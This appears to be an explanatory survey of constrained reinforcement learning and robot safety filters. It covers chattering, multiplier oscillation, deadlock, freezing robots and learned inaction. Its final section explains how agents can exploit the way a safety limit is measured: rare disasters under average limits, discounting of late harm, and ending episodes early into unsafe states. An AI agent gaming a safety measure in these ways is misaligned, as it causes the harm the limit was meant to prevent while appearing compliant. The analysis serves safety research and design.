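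Hanan, Jbara and Levant (2023) list smoothing, this use of derivatives, and redesigning the digital version of the rule as the three main ways to reduce chattering. Acary, Brogliato and Orlov (2012) take the third approach in *Chattering-Free Digital Sliding-Mode Control With State Observer and Disturbance Rejection*, using the fact that exactly on the surface the push may take any value between its two extremes. In the robot example, when the robot is within 0.2 metres of the edge, the controller can choose the speed that brings x to zero at the next step. With a drift of 1 metre per second, the robot then stays 0.1 metres inside the area, and that offset shrinks with the sampling interval.

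### The multiplier's bang-bang response

The same abrupt rule appears in constrained training if the multiplier responds fully to each policy instead of moving in small steps. For a fixed policy with average reward J and average cost c, the Lagrangian is J − λ(c − d). J is constant here, so the multiplier that lowers this score the most is the one that minimises

λ(d − c), for λ between 0 and a cap λ_max.

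This is a straight line in λ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If the cost is below the limit, the line slopes up and the best multiplier is 0. If the cost is above the limit, the line slopes down and the best multiplier is λ_max. If the cost equals the limit, every value is equally good. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and point out that the response is bang-bang even when the cost estimates are exact.

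With a cap of 10, the delivery robot's penalty per collision would be zero at an average of 4.9 collisions and the full 10 at an average of 5.1. At a penalty of 10, the net reward is −70 for the corridor and −14 for the detour, so the best policy is to stay parked. A parked robot has no collisions, so the penalty returns to zero and the corridor becomes the best option again. If the policy also adjusted fully to each change in the penalty, the robot would alternate between driving recklessly through the corridor and staying parked.

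A policy that moves gradually produces sliding-mode chattering. In the toy model, whose cost limit is 1, the policy moves by 1 − λ at each update, and the multiplier λ is capped at 2. When the cost is 0.5, the multiplier is 0, so the cost rises to 1.5. The multiplier then becomes 2, and the cost falls back to 0.5. The multiplier averages 1, which is the correct value, but it is not 1 at any update.

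The ordinary multiplier update takes small steps and usually avoids the bang-bang response, although Stooke and colleagues' fastest integral controllers came close to it. Yu and colleagues distinguish this response, which occurs even when the policy is held fixed, from the oscillation of ordinary training, which requires the policy and the multiplier to keep changing in response to each other. Rewarding randomness in the policy, as Ding and colleagues' regularised method does, doesn't remove the bang-bang response, because the bonus for randomness is also constant once the policy is fixed.

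### A smooth replacement

Adding λ²/(2β) to the multiplier's objective bends the straight line into a curve with a single lowest point, at

λ = β(c − d),

or at the nearest end of the range if this falls outside it. This is the multiplier's version of the linear band, and β sets the slope. It also leaves an offset. The delivery robot needs a price of 2/3, so with β = 1 its cost would have to be 5.67 collisions instead of 5. Raising β to 10 reduces the offset to 0.07 but makes the response ten times as steep.

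Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps this quadratic term and makes the penalty begin before the limit. Let R and C be the total reward and cost of a single episode. For each batch of episodes, SDLA picks the multiplier that minimises

τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β),

where E is the average over episodes and τ sets how strongly the method favours high-scoring ones. Setting the slope to zero gives

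λ = β(c + m(λ) − d),

again within the range from 0 to the cap. Here m(λ) is a second average of the episode costs, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised reward, R − λC. Raising the multiplier reduces the weight on costly episodes, so m falls and moderates the response.

If every episode had the same cost, m would equal c and the penalty would begin at half the limit. With a limit of 25 and the default β of 0.1, the multiplier would be zero at a cost of 12.5 and 2.5 at a cost of 25. SDLA finds the value by repeatedly discarding a third of the remaining range, so the engineer doesn't need to choose a learning rate for the multiplier. Fifteen rounds narrow a range of 10 to about 0.02.

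Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with the ordinary multiplier on simulated walking robots that incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit. Both used PPO and a cost limit of 25. The table covers all of training, and its last column gives the average change in the multiplier between updates.

| Robot and multiplier | Updates over the limit | Average excess | Crossings of the limit, per 100 updates | Change in multiplier |
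|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, ordinary | 38.7% | 3.25 | 5.2 | 0.0075 |
| Ant, SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 3.4 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 41.7% | 4.90 | 9.0 | 0.0115 |
| Walker2d, SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 4.0 | 0.1154 |

SDLA's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as the ordinary multiplier, yet cost crossed the limit less often. A response can be fast and still be smooth, meaning that it doesn't jump at the boundary. On Ant, the final reward was nearly the same with both multipliers (3,200 with SDLA and 3,206 with the ordinary one).

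Much of the improvement seems to come from starting the penalty early. Yu and colleagues tested a version with the quadratic term and the weighted average that compared the weighted cost with the full limit. On Ant, it was over the limit for 52.9% of updates, which is worse than the ordinary multiplier. Comparing the weighted cost with half the limit reduced this to 24.8%, and the full method, which also uses the batch's plain average, reduced it to 6.7%. When they removed only the quadratic term from the full method, the multiplier's average change rose to 0.80, but the final cost was 12 and the reward fell by less than 4%. The quadratic term therefore steadies the multiplier, while the early penalty does more to keep the cost within the limit. As in the robot example, the designer has to leave a margin below the limit, although on Ant this sacrificed little reward.

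They also used HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees first-person images. Among the methods compared, only SDLA had an average cost within the limit in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty. Its average reward exceeded that of human players in six of them. The results for the other methods, including PID control, came from archived runs, usually three per setting, while SDLA had five. The human figures are averages over ten episodes.

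Yu and colleagues' convergence proof, like Ding and colleagues' main results, doesn't cover deep networks. It also requires the feedback loop to be weak enough that the policy's sensitivity to the multiplier, times the multiplier's sensitivity to the policy, is less than 1. A larger β tightens the bound on violations but makes this condition harder to meet, because it increases the multiplier's sensitivity to the policy. Training reaches the best policy within the limit only if β has a particular value, which depends on the unknown optimal multiplier.

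### Alternating between reward steps and cost steps

Some training methods have no multiplier and choose at each update which goal to work on. CRPO, for example, takes a step to raise reward when the measured cost is within its limit and a step to lower cost when it isn't. This is the sliding mode rule applied once per update. In the toy model with steps of 0.1, cost rises to 1.05, falls to 0.95 and rises again, crossing the limit at every update. Nothing accumulates, so windup can't occur, but a reward step may undo part of the cost step before it. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) identifies this back-and-forth near the limit as a weakness of CRPO.

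Their alternative, soft switching, puts a band around the limit. Training only lowers cost when cost is above the band and only raises reward when cost is below it. Inside the band, each update averages the two gradients. If they are more than 90 degrees apart, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other before averaging. To a first approximation, the adjusted reward step no longer raises cost and the adjusted cost step no longer lowers reward.

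The toy model can move in only one dimension, where the two gradients are exactly opposed. The adjustment leaves no gradient, so the policy stops as soon as it enters the band. A network with many weights can move in other directions, but Gu and colleagues saw something similar with a walking robot. With a fixed band of 20 on either side of the limit, the cost converged to the edge of the band. When they gradually shrank the band to nothing during training, the cost converged to the limit and the reward remained good.

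Soft switching earned more reward at lower cost than CRPO on two tasks in Gu and colleagues' own benchmark, a walking robot and a humanoid that had to stand up. It also stayed within the limit on two OmniSafe tasks where PPO with a multiplier did not. Gu and colleagues reported learning curves of reward and cost but didn't count how often the methods switched goals, so their results support the claim of a better balance between reward and cost more directly than the claim of less switching.

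### Telling chattering from a slower oscillation

A value that swings around a limit could be chattering or showing the oscillation of an integral controller, and the two need different remedies. Speed alone can't distinguish them, because whether a swing counts as fast depends on the time scale. Levant gives the example of the temperature in London, which barely changes in an hour but fluctuates rapidly when time is measured in years. It is more reliable to change one part of the system and see how the swings respond.

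| Change | Chattering at an abrupt boundary | Oscillation of an integral loop |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the sampling interval and any delay | Swings become half as large and twice as frequent | Period hardly changes |
| Replace the abrupt rule with a gentle slope | Swings stop, leaving an offset | No effect, since the response was already gradual |
| Freeze the multiplier during training | Switching within an episode continues | Swings from update to update stop |
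| Add a proportional term to the multiplier | No effect within an episode | Swings shrink |

In the toy model's 63-update cycle, cost crosses the limit twice, or about 3 times per 100 updates. Under CRPO's rule in the same model, cost crosses the limit on every update. With the ordinary multiplier in Yu and colleagues' tests, it crossed 5 to 9 times per 100 updates, which is much closer to the rate in the 63-update cycle, although noise may account for some of those crossings.

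Oscillation during training and chattering can also occur together. If a policy's training oscillates, the robot may chatter at some checkpoints and not at others, and a steadier multiplier would not necessarily stop the chattering.

### Switching actions while the robot runs

Yu and colleagues measured crossings between training updates, and Gu and colleagues plotted rewards and costs. Neither group recorded how often the robots' actions changed direction, so their results can't show whether the trained policies chatter. Chattering needs only a rule that switches abruptly and a delay, and a safety filter can supply the rule.

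Suppose the delivery robot's policy heads into the marked-off area at 1 metre per second, and a filter adds 2 metres per second in the opposite direction whenever the robot is inside. At ten readings a second, the robot moves 0.1 metres in and 0.1 metres out, reversing at every reading. The policy and the filter each supply half of the sliding mode rule. A filter that looks one step ahead would instead stop the robot just short of the edge. But if noisy readings make the next step appear safe at one moment and unsafe at the next, the robot will start and brake repeatedly.

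A designer can discourage this by penalising changes in action. If a* is the action that would be best without the penalty, the controller chooses the action a that minimises

(a − a*)² + w(a − a_prev)²,

where a_prev is the previous action and w is the weight on smoothness. The solution is a = (a* + w·a_prev)/(1 + w). With w = 1, the robot goes halfway from its old speed to the new one at each step. At the edge of the marked-off area, it ends up moving at a third of a metre per second instead of 1. It still reverses ten times a second, so a count of switches would show no improvement, while Levant's measure would fall by two thirds.

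The penalty also slows emergency stops. From 1 metre per second, the robot's speed falls to 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and it travels another 0.1 metres in all, or 0.4 metres with w = 4. In reinforcement learning, the designer would usually subtract the smoothness penalty from the reward during training, and so would again have to choose a fixed penalty by hand.

The order of the smoothing and the filter also matters. Smoothing after the filter can weaken the filter's stop commands, while smoothing before it lets the filter brake at full strength but also switch abruptly. One compromise is to apply hysteresis or a dwell time in only one direction, so that the robot brakes at once but waits before moving again. This limits switching without delaying any stop. But if the path must be clear for two seconds before the robot moves, and someone walks past every second and a half, the robot will never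 move.

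## How agents come to stop acting

A robot may stand still because its safety rule makes it wait for a gap that never comes, which is a deadlock, or because standing still scored best in training, which is learned inaction. An engineer can usually tell the two apart from the safety filter's log. In a deadlock, the policy keeps outputting movement commands and the filter keeps changing them to zero, so the intervention rate is close to 100%. In learned inaction, the policy itself outputs zero movement, so the filter has nothing to change. A deadlock also depends on where the robot is, while a robot that has learned inaction will stand still even on an empty floor.

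### When standing still scores best

Suppose each delivery earns the robot a reward of 1 and causes 0.2 collisions on average. With a multiplier of λ on collisions, a delivery has a net value of 1 − 0.2λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 5. Standing still then becomes the best policy, as it does when a fixed penalty is too high, and an algorithm that learns to stand still is working correctly.

The robot has no reason to move again until the multiplier falls back below 5, which takes a long time when the limit is tight. A parked robot has no collisions, so each update lowers the multiplier by only K_I·d. With K_I = 0.01 and a limit of 0.05 collisions per shift, the multiplier falls by 0.0005 per update and takes 10,000 updates to go from 10 to 5. It can rise much faster. A robot that makes 10 deliveries per shift averages 2 collisions, which raises the multiplier by 0.0195 per update. If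 the policy keeps making deliveries at that rate after the multiplier reaches 5, the multiplier climbs to 10 in about 256 updates. With a limit of zero, the multiplier never falls and the robot stays parked for the rest of training.

PID control doesn't solve this. With a K_P of 1, the proportional term drops from 1.95 to −0.05 when the robot parks, which helps at first, but the accumulated sum still falls by only 0.0005 per update. Capping the multiplier helps if the cap is low enough. The cap of 100 in some implementations allows a wait of 190,000 updates, while a cap of 6 allows only 2,000. To choose a low enough cap, the designer would need to know the multiplier's approximate break-even value.

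The parked robot's loss depends on what else it could do. At 0.2 collisions per delivery, a limit of 0.05 collisions per shift permits only one delivery every four shifts, so the robot loses little by staying parked. But suppose driving more slowly causes only 0.005 collisions per delivery. The robot could then make 10 deliveries per shift within the limit, and each would net 0.95 even at a multiplier of 10. Standing still would no longer be the best policy, but the robot would have to try driving slowly to learn this.

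### Lost exploration and overestimated costs

The policy learns from what the robot does, so a parked robot gives it little to learn from. Suppose the policy starts a delivery with probability p, and one output of the network sets p through an S-shaped function. The learning signal for that output is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about 250 times weaker at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. Examples also become rare. At p = 0.001, with 100 chances to start a delivery in each batch, about nine batches in ten would contain no deliveries. The robot may therefore stay parked long after the multiplier has fallen below 5. A bonus for randomness, like the one in Ding and colleagues' regularised method, counters this by keeping p away from zero.

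Overestimating the cost of moving also favours inaction. Many algorithms use a safety critic, a network that estimates the future cost of each action, and some designers deliberately make it overestimate. If the critic puts a delivery at 0.4 collisions instead of 0.2, standing still looks best at any multiplier above 2.5. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) points out that raising the estimates can also shrink the differences in estimated cost between actions. If the crowded corridor and a quieter route appear equally costly, the critic doesn't show the policy how to become safer while still delivering, and learning stalls.

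Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the caution where the critic is most uncertain. It scores each action by how much training on it would change the critic's weights. The upward bias grows with this score and doubles where the predicted cost is above the batch average. The method then trains the critic on the most uncertain examples, towards values interpolated from similar but less uncertain ones. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode on four of their six tasks.

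| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, cluttered goal task | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Car, cluttered button task | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm, reaching | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah, running | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

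On the cluttered button task, agents trained with the ordinary critic lost two thirds of the unconstrained agent's reward, while those trained with the new critic lost none and still had a 39% lower cost. The main claim of about 40% fewer violations seems to be based on comparisons like this one, with an agent that had no safety critic. On the two Car tasks, the cost with the new critic was only 3% to 4% lower than with the conservative critic.

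The table also doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because the conservative critic earned more than the ordinary one on three of these four tasks. The evidence for flattening is more direct. On the cluttered goal task, Bethell and colleagues compared the slopes of each critic's cost map with the true slopes and found a mean squared error of 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for their own. Yet the conservative critic's policy earned nearly as much as theirs on that task, so inaccurate slopes don't always lead to a bad policy.

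### A penalty that fades inside the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, attribute some overcaution to the shape of the penalty. A penalty that begins only at the safety limit changes abruptly there. Adding an incentive for staying below the limit makes the change less abrupt, but if that incentive grows at a constant rate as the agent gets safer, it can outweigh the task reward. In their example, a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond takes such a wide path around the water that it never gets there.

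IP3O weakens the incentive to reduce cost as the agent moves further below the limit. Let x be the excess cost, which is negative below the limit. The penalty is ηx above the limit and ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) below it, where η sets the penalty's strength and α sets how quickly the incentive fades. The penalty therefore rises with cost at a rate of η above the limit and ηe^(x/α) below it.

The parked robot has a limit of 0.05, so x = −0.05. With η = 10 and α = 0.05, the penalty weight is 3.7, and deliveries again earn more reward than staying parked. The penalty weight doesn't accumulate, so the robot doesn't have to wait 10,000 updates for it to fall. With α = 0.5, the penalty weight is 9.0 and the robot stays parked. The weight has to fall enough between x = 0 and x = −0.05 for deliveries to resume. If the limit is zero, x can't go below 0, so the weight can't fall at all.

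In experiments with a cost limit of 25, Hazra and colleagues set α to 0.5 for running robots, 0.1 for Safety Gymnasium and 1.0 for a third set of tasks. Of the methods compared, IP3O had the lowest total violations on the first and third sets and close to the lowest on Safety Gymnasium. When they varied α on two running robots, 0.1 gave more reward but frequent violations, and values above 0.5 added little safety. On the third set, the strong incentive slightly reduced the reward. Since they picked a different α for each set, the results show that a fading penalty can balance reward and safety well, but the designer still has to tune α.

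### Deadlock at an obstacle

A robot with a perfectly good policy can still stop at run time, and the simplest cases involve a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's position that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only velocities for which

h' ≥ −γh,

where h' is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and at the boundary h may not fall any further. Among the velocities that pass, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

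Suppose a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre stands between the delivery robot, treated as a point, and its target. Let h = r² − 1, where r is the robot's distance in metres from the pillar's centre. Driving straight at the pillar at speed v changes h at a rate of −2rv, so with γ = 1 the filter allows a speed of at most (r² − 1)/(2r). This limit is 0.75 metres per second at r = 2, 0.42 at r = 1.5, 0.10 at r = 1.1, and zero at the surface.

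When the robot is at the surface, directly behind the pillar, the policy proposes moving straight ahead at 1 metre per second. The filter allows any sideways speed w, but it selects the permitted velocity closest to the proposal. A sideways velocity differs from the proposal by √(1 + w²), which is smallest when w is zero, so the robot stops even though it could drive round the pillar.

A small push frees the robot. If the target is far away and the push moves the robot round the surface by an angle θ, part of the proposed velocity then points along the surface, away from the sticking point. This moves the robot at a speed of sin θ, which increases as it goes further round. Starting 1 centimetre off the line, the robot takes 5.3 seconds to reach the side of the pillar, where the way ahead is clear.

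The same push fails when the robot is stuck at a flat wall. Suppose the wall is 4 metres wide and the target is 3 metres behind its middle. If someone pushes the robot half a metre to the left of the middle, the direction to the target slants back to the right. The filter removes only the part of the velocity that points into the wall, so the robot slides back towards the middle at 0.16 metres per second. The push would free the robot only if it moved the robot past the end of the wall.

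*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives a general test for such traps. It studies a common controller that treats safety as a hard constraint and progress as a soft one. Progress means reducing a function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The robot can stop on the boundary where V and h rise fastest in the same direction. Let c be the ratio of V's slope to h's slope in that direction. For a robot that can move in any direction, the stopping point is a trap if V curves more sharply along the boundary than c times h does. A flat wall's h doesn't curve, so the wall traps such a robot under any V that curves upwards.

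Round obstacles can also trap a robot. In their example, V counts squared sideways error six times as heavily as squared forward error, and the obstacle has a radius of 1.5 with its centre 3 units from the target. The stopping point is 4.5 units from the target, so c = 4.5/1.5 = 3. Along the surface, the test gives a positive value, 6 − 3 = 3, so the robot slides back to the stopping point after a push. With equal weights, the value would be 1 − 3 = −2, and the robot would slide further away. In their simulation, even a robot that started well away from the obstacle ended up in the trap.

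Reis and colleagues removed the trap by letting the controller rotate V as the robot nears the obstacle and adding a constraint that keeps the two directions from lining up. Every path they simulated with these changes reached the target. Their proof rules out stopping points on the boundary but doesn't show that the robot always reaches the target.

Later work found that the problem is general. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) works out where all the stopping points lie for a broad class of systems and proposes a modified controller. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that unwanted stopping points can occur even without an obstacle. In its example, a robot that can move in any direction inside an empty, bounded area has two of them. One repels the robot in some directions, and the other is stable and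 can trap it.

### Why some starting points must fail

No continuous rule can remove every dead end. Some starting positions lead the robot past the pillar on the left and others on the right. Because a small change in the start makes only a small change in the route under such a rule, there must be starts in between from which the robot passes on neither side. *Stability and stabilization* illustrates this with a dog that has to get round a block to reach a cat, where the dog's choice between left and right must change abruptly somewhere.

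The general result, due to Milnor, is that if a smooth rule that depends only on position brings the robot stably to a target, the set of starting points that succeed must be shaped like empty space, with no holes. Imagine robots starting at every point of a loop around the pillar. If they all drove to the target, the loop would shrink to a point without crossing the pillar, which is impossible. Each round obstacle adds at least one stopping point (*Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance*, 2023). The same limitation applies to control barrier functions (*A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, 2019).

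The theorem implies only that a mild kind of failure is unavoidable. At the pillar, the robot fails only if it starts exactly on the line through the centre. The flat wall traps every robot in a whole region behind it. The theorem doesn't require this, so an engineer should treat it as a design fault.

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) explains how indecision can arise in practice, using the old puzzle of an ass that starves between two equal bales of hay. If the bales are at positions 0 and 1, an ass that starts at either bale stays there. If the ass's later position depends continuously on where it starts, then at any given time, some range of starting positions must leave it between the bales. Lamport's principle is that no mechanism can always make a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a quantity that varies continuously.

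In the pillar example, a robot that starts 1 centimetre off the line needs 5.3 seconds to get round to the side. It needs 7.6 seconds if it starts 1 millimetre off, and 9.9 if it starts a tenth of a millimetre off. No time limit covers every start, but each extra 2.3 seconds cuts the range of starts that leave the robot stuck to a tenth of its width. Computer designers rely on the same effect. The chance that a well-designed circuit has not settled falls exponentially with time, so a short extra wait makes the chance of failure negligible.

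Lamport argues that telling the machine to stop or take a default action when it can't decide, as people often suggest, doesn't solve the problem. The machine must then decide whether it is undecided, which is another decision of the same kind. Random noise doesn't solve the problem either. It prevents anyone from deliberately balancing a robot on the line, but it is as likely to push a robot onto the line as off it.

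### The freezing robot

A robot that plans several seconds ahead can stop while everyone is still some distance away. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

Uncertainty is the obvious explanation for why an agent stops. A planner that predicts each person's movement separately becomes less sure of their positions the further ahead it looks. Suppose the uncertainty grows by half a metre to each side for every second of prediction. After two seconds, the area each person might occupy would be 2 metres wide, so the planner would treat two people walking side by side as blocking a 4-metre corridor.

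Trautman and Krause argued that the underlying problem has little to do with uncertainty, although better prediction would delay the freezing. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, supports this with a case in which the planner is given everyone's exact future path but treats those paths as fixed. Each additional person fills more of the floor, so the robot's best path keeps getting worse, and in a dense enough crowd no acceptable path is left. People get through crowds because they make room for each other. A planner that leaves this out will send the robot the long way round two people walking side by side, even if they would have stepped apart.

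Trautman's planner therefore predicts the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate prediction for each, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of paths at every moment. With typical settings, the factor is about 0.01 when two paths meet and close to 1 when they are far apart. In the most probable combination, everybody changes course a little, and the robot follows the path assigned to it there. Trautman rejects a simpler model in which people always give way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. If a person doesn't make room as the robot gets closer, observations of their movement come to outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes round them.

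He tested this in 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, with overhead cameras tracking the diners. At densities near 1 person per square metre, the fullest version of the planner did about as well as people driving the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby people was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

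Agents that assume others will cooperate can still freeze. The standard avoidance method ORCA assumes that each party takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision, as *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots, notes. It freezes in dense crowds because the set of velocities it considers safe can shrink to nothing. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated a robot crossing a 3-metre square. As the number of pedestrians rose from 11 to 21, the share of runs in which ORCA reached the goal without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8%, although it knew everyone's exact position and velocity.

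Zhang and colleagues trained their own policy with 11 to 16 pedestrians. With 21, its success rate was still 86.4%, and it was nearly stationary for less than 1% of the time. They warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing, so they add a smaller penalty for coming close to people and reduce it as the crowd gets denser. Without this scaling, the success rate with 21 pedestrians was 80.4%, and without the extra penalty it was 79.6%. The policy has no explicit model of cooperation, but it may have learned by trial and error how the simulated pedestrians respond, and real pedestrians might respond differently.

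Learned policies can also freeze. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a sidewalk robot that stops repeatedly in a narrow passage with pedestrians and other robots until someone intervenes. At a crossing, it stays put as long as a pedestrian remains nearby, although it could edge forward for a better view.

### Ways out of a deadlock

Milnor's theorem applies to rules that depend only on the robot's position, so one way around it is to give the controller a memory. The delivery robot could choose to pass the pillar on the left, store that choice, and keep to it until the other side is better by a clear margin. This margin, a form of hysteresis, keeps the robot from chattering between left and right. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, use this kind of memory-based switching to steer a point-like robot around any number of ellipsoidal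 obstacles. Memory also helps at the flat wall, if the robot keeps moving sideways until it has passed the end.

Several robots can block each other even on an open floor. If two arrive at a crossing together and both give way, neither moves. If both then set off and brake again, they are in a livelock, in which they keep adjusting without getting anywhere. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, deal with this by making indecision unstable. Each robot has a decision variable z, and it speeds up when z is positive and slows down when z is negative. Near z = 0, where nobody has a preference, a difference between the robots' decisions changes roughly as

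τz' = (ag − ρ)z.

Here τ sets the speed of the response, ρ pulls the decision back to zero, a is the robot's basic level of attention, and g measures how strongly a difference in speed adds to the evidence about which robot should go first. When the conflict is minor, ag is below ρ and small differences die out. As a collision becomes more likely, g rises until ag exceeds ρ. Even the smallest difference in arrival times then grows, so one robot speeds up and the other slows down, through the same helpful instability as in the pillar example, built in here on purpose.

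Sinhmar and colleagues prove that their robots neither collide nor deadlock, and that every conflict clears in finite time. The proof requires every robot to run the same method and excludes head-on encounters, which the robots handle by planning a new path. It also assumes some small asymmetry to start the process. Such an assumption is necessary because, by Lamport's principle, a perfectly symmetrical group would stay undecided. In practice, noise and slight differences between robots supply the asymmetry.

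Other designs resolve deadlocks after they occur. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), a robot counts as stalled when the forces pulling it in different directions nearly cancel. The system then picks one stalled robot at random to go first, favouring those that have had priority less often. If two of three stalled robots have each had priority once and the third never has, a typical setting would give the third a 58% chance and the others 21% each. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) checks for robots that have slowed down together or stopped reaching their waypoints, and hands the group to a planner that works out paths for all of them.

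Tie-breaking is simple and doesn't require predicting what others will do, but it works only among machines that follow the result. A robot can't assign a pedestrian a turn, so around people it has to rely on a model of how they will respond. If that model overestimates how much they will cooperate, the robot again risks the collisions that stopping was meant to avoid.

### When stopping is the right action

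If people fill the corridor and there is no other route, the robot should wait. It should also stay parked if the limit is zero and every possible delivery carries some risk, because that limit rules out all deliveries. Changing the training algorithm would not help in that case. The managers would have to change the limit or give the robot a safer way to drive. The same can be true when the robot has several limits and cannot meet them all at once.

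Stopping is a safe default only where the robot can safely stay. Lamport compares a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road with one at a railway crossing. The first can slow down while choosing a side, and the worst outcome is a long wait in front of the tree. If the second hesitates halfway across, stopping leaves the car in the path of the train. Two aircraft on a collision course can't stop at all. For such cases the designer has to make the decision while there is still time to spare, or settle it in advance with a fixed rule.

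Even a justified stop needs a time limit, since the robot may not be able to tell whether it is trapped or the crowd is about to clear. When the time is up, the robot can try a stored detour, ask the people in front of it to move, or call for help. It should not loosen the safety filter, because the people who made it stop may still be there. Likewise, in the shared-workspace design, a robot that wins priority over the other robots still has to keep clear of every human.

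## How agents exploit the way a limit is measured

A robot that has stopped is easier to notice than one that stays within its limit as measured while causing the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

An agent can exceed an average cost limit in some episodes without gaming it. Extra safety usually reduces reward, so the best policy under such a limit tends to have an average cost equal to the limit. In one Safety Gym task, a robot must drive around a circle without crossing a boundary. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, note that its best path runs along the outermost edge. If the costs of single episodes scatter evenly around the limit, about half of them exceed it, which a designer accepts by limiting only the average.

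An agent exploits a gap in a measure when the gap lets it earn reward by causing harm, so training favours the harmful behaviour. An agent can also cause harm that the measure doesn't count without gaining anything, because training gave it no reason to stop.

### Rare disasters under an average limit

Safety Gym's usual limit is an average safety cost of 25 per episode. A robot can meet it with nine episodes at zero cost and a tenth at 250. It could exploit this by taking a shortcut that saves time in every episode but goes badly wrong in one out of ten. Under an average limit, that shortcut is as acceptable as a route with 25 light bumps per episode, so training favors whichever earns more reward.

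Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for such policies by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the cost of the ten worst. On Point's goal task, the CPO algorithm had an average cost of 19 overall but 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. An algorithm of their own averaged 20 on a pushing task and 204 in its worst tenth. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, the unsafe steps built up over much of the episode rather than coming from a single accident.

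Neither agent seems to have benefited, and both look like agents trained on a poor measure. CPO earned a reward of 2.9 on the goal task, compared with about 25 for three less safe algorithms, and the other agent earned roughly zero.

Averaging across training updates can also hide violations. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that earlier guarantees for primal-dual learning let extra caution in one round cancel out a violation in another. They proved the first guarantee that doesn't allow this.

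### Harm that comes late

Most of these algorithms discount future costs when they train the policy, often by 1% per step. At that rate, a collision counts for 37% of its full cost if it comes 100 steps later, 5% after 300 steps and less than 1% after 500.

Discounting can favor an action that brings an immediate reward but does harm much later. Suppose the delivery robot saves time worth 0.1 deliveries by leaving a parcel in a corridor, and 300 steps later someone trips over it, which counts as 1 unit of harm. With a multiplier of 1, discounting reduces the penalty for the fall to about 0.05, so leaving the parcel there scores better. Discounting doesn't by itself encourage a robot to postpone collisions, because rewards usually shrink at the same rate.

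A limit on the discounted total also allows more unsafe steps than it appears to. A robot that is unsafe on 250 of its 1,000 steps, spread evenly, has a discounted cost of about 25. The trainer can avoid this problem by setting the multiplier from undiscounted totals. The multiplier then rises until the undiscounted total meets the limit, but the policy still learns mainly to avoid harm that soon follows its actions.

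The algorithms in Tetteh and Fleming's tests learned from discounted costs, but the evaluation added up undiscounted costs. The tests didn't compare different discounts, so they can't show how much of the harm came from this mismatch. The arithmetic shows that an agent could exploit discounting, but it doesn't show that these agents did.

### Ending the episode early

Penalties add up step by step, so an episode that ends early has less time to collect them. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how an agent can exploit this. Each move scores −1, the goal is two moves away, and an unsafe state that also ends the episode is one move away. Reaching the goal scores −2 and entering the unsafe state scores −1, so the best policy is to enter the unsafe state.

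A penalty larger than 2 for entering the unsafe state fixes the example. More generally, when the best reward on a step is zero or more, the reward for an unsafe ending must be below

(R_min − R_max) × D/C.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards on a step. D is the longest average time any policy takes to end the episode, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In the example, this gives (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2. If outcomes depend mostly on luck, C is close to zero and the penalty has to be very large.

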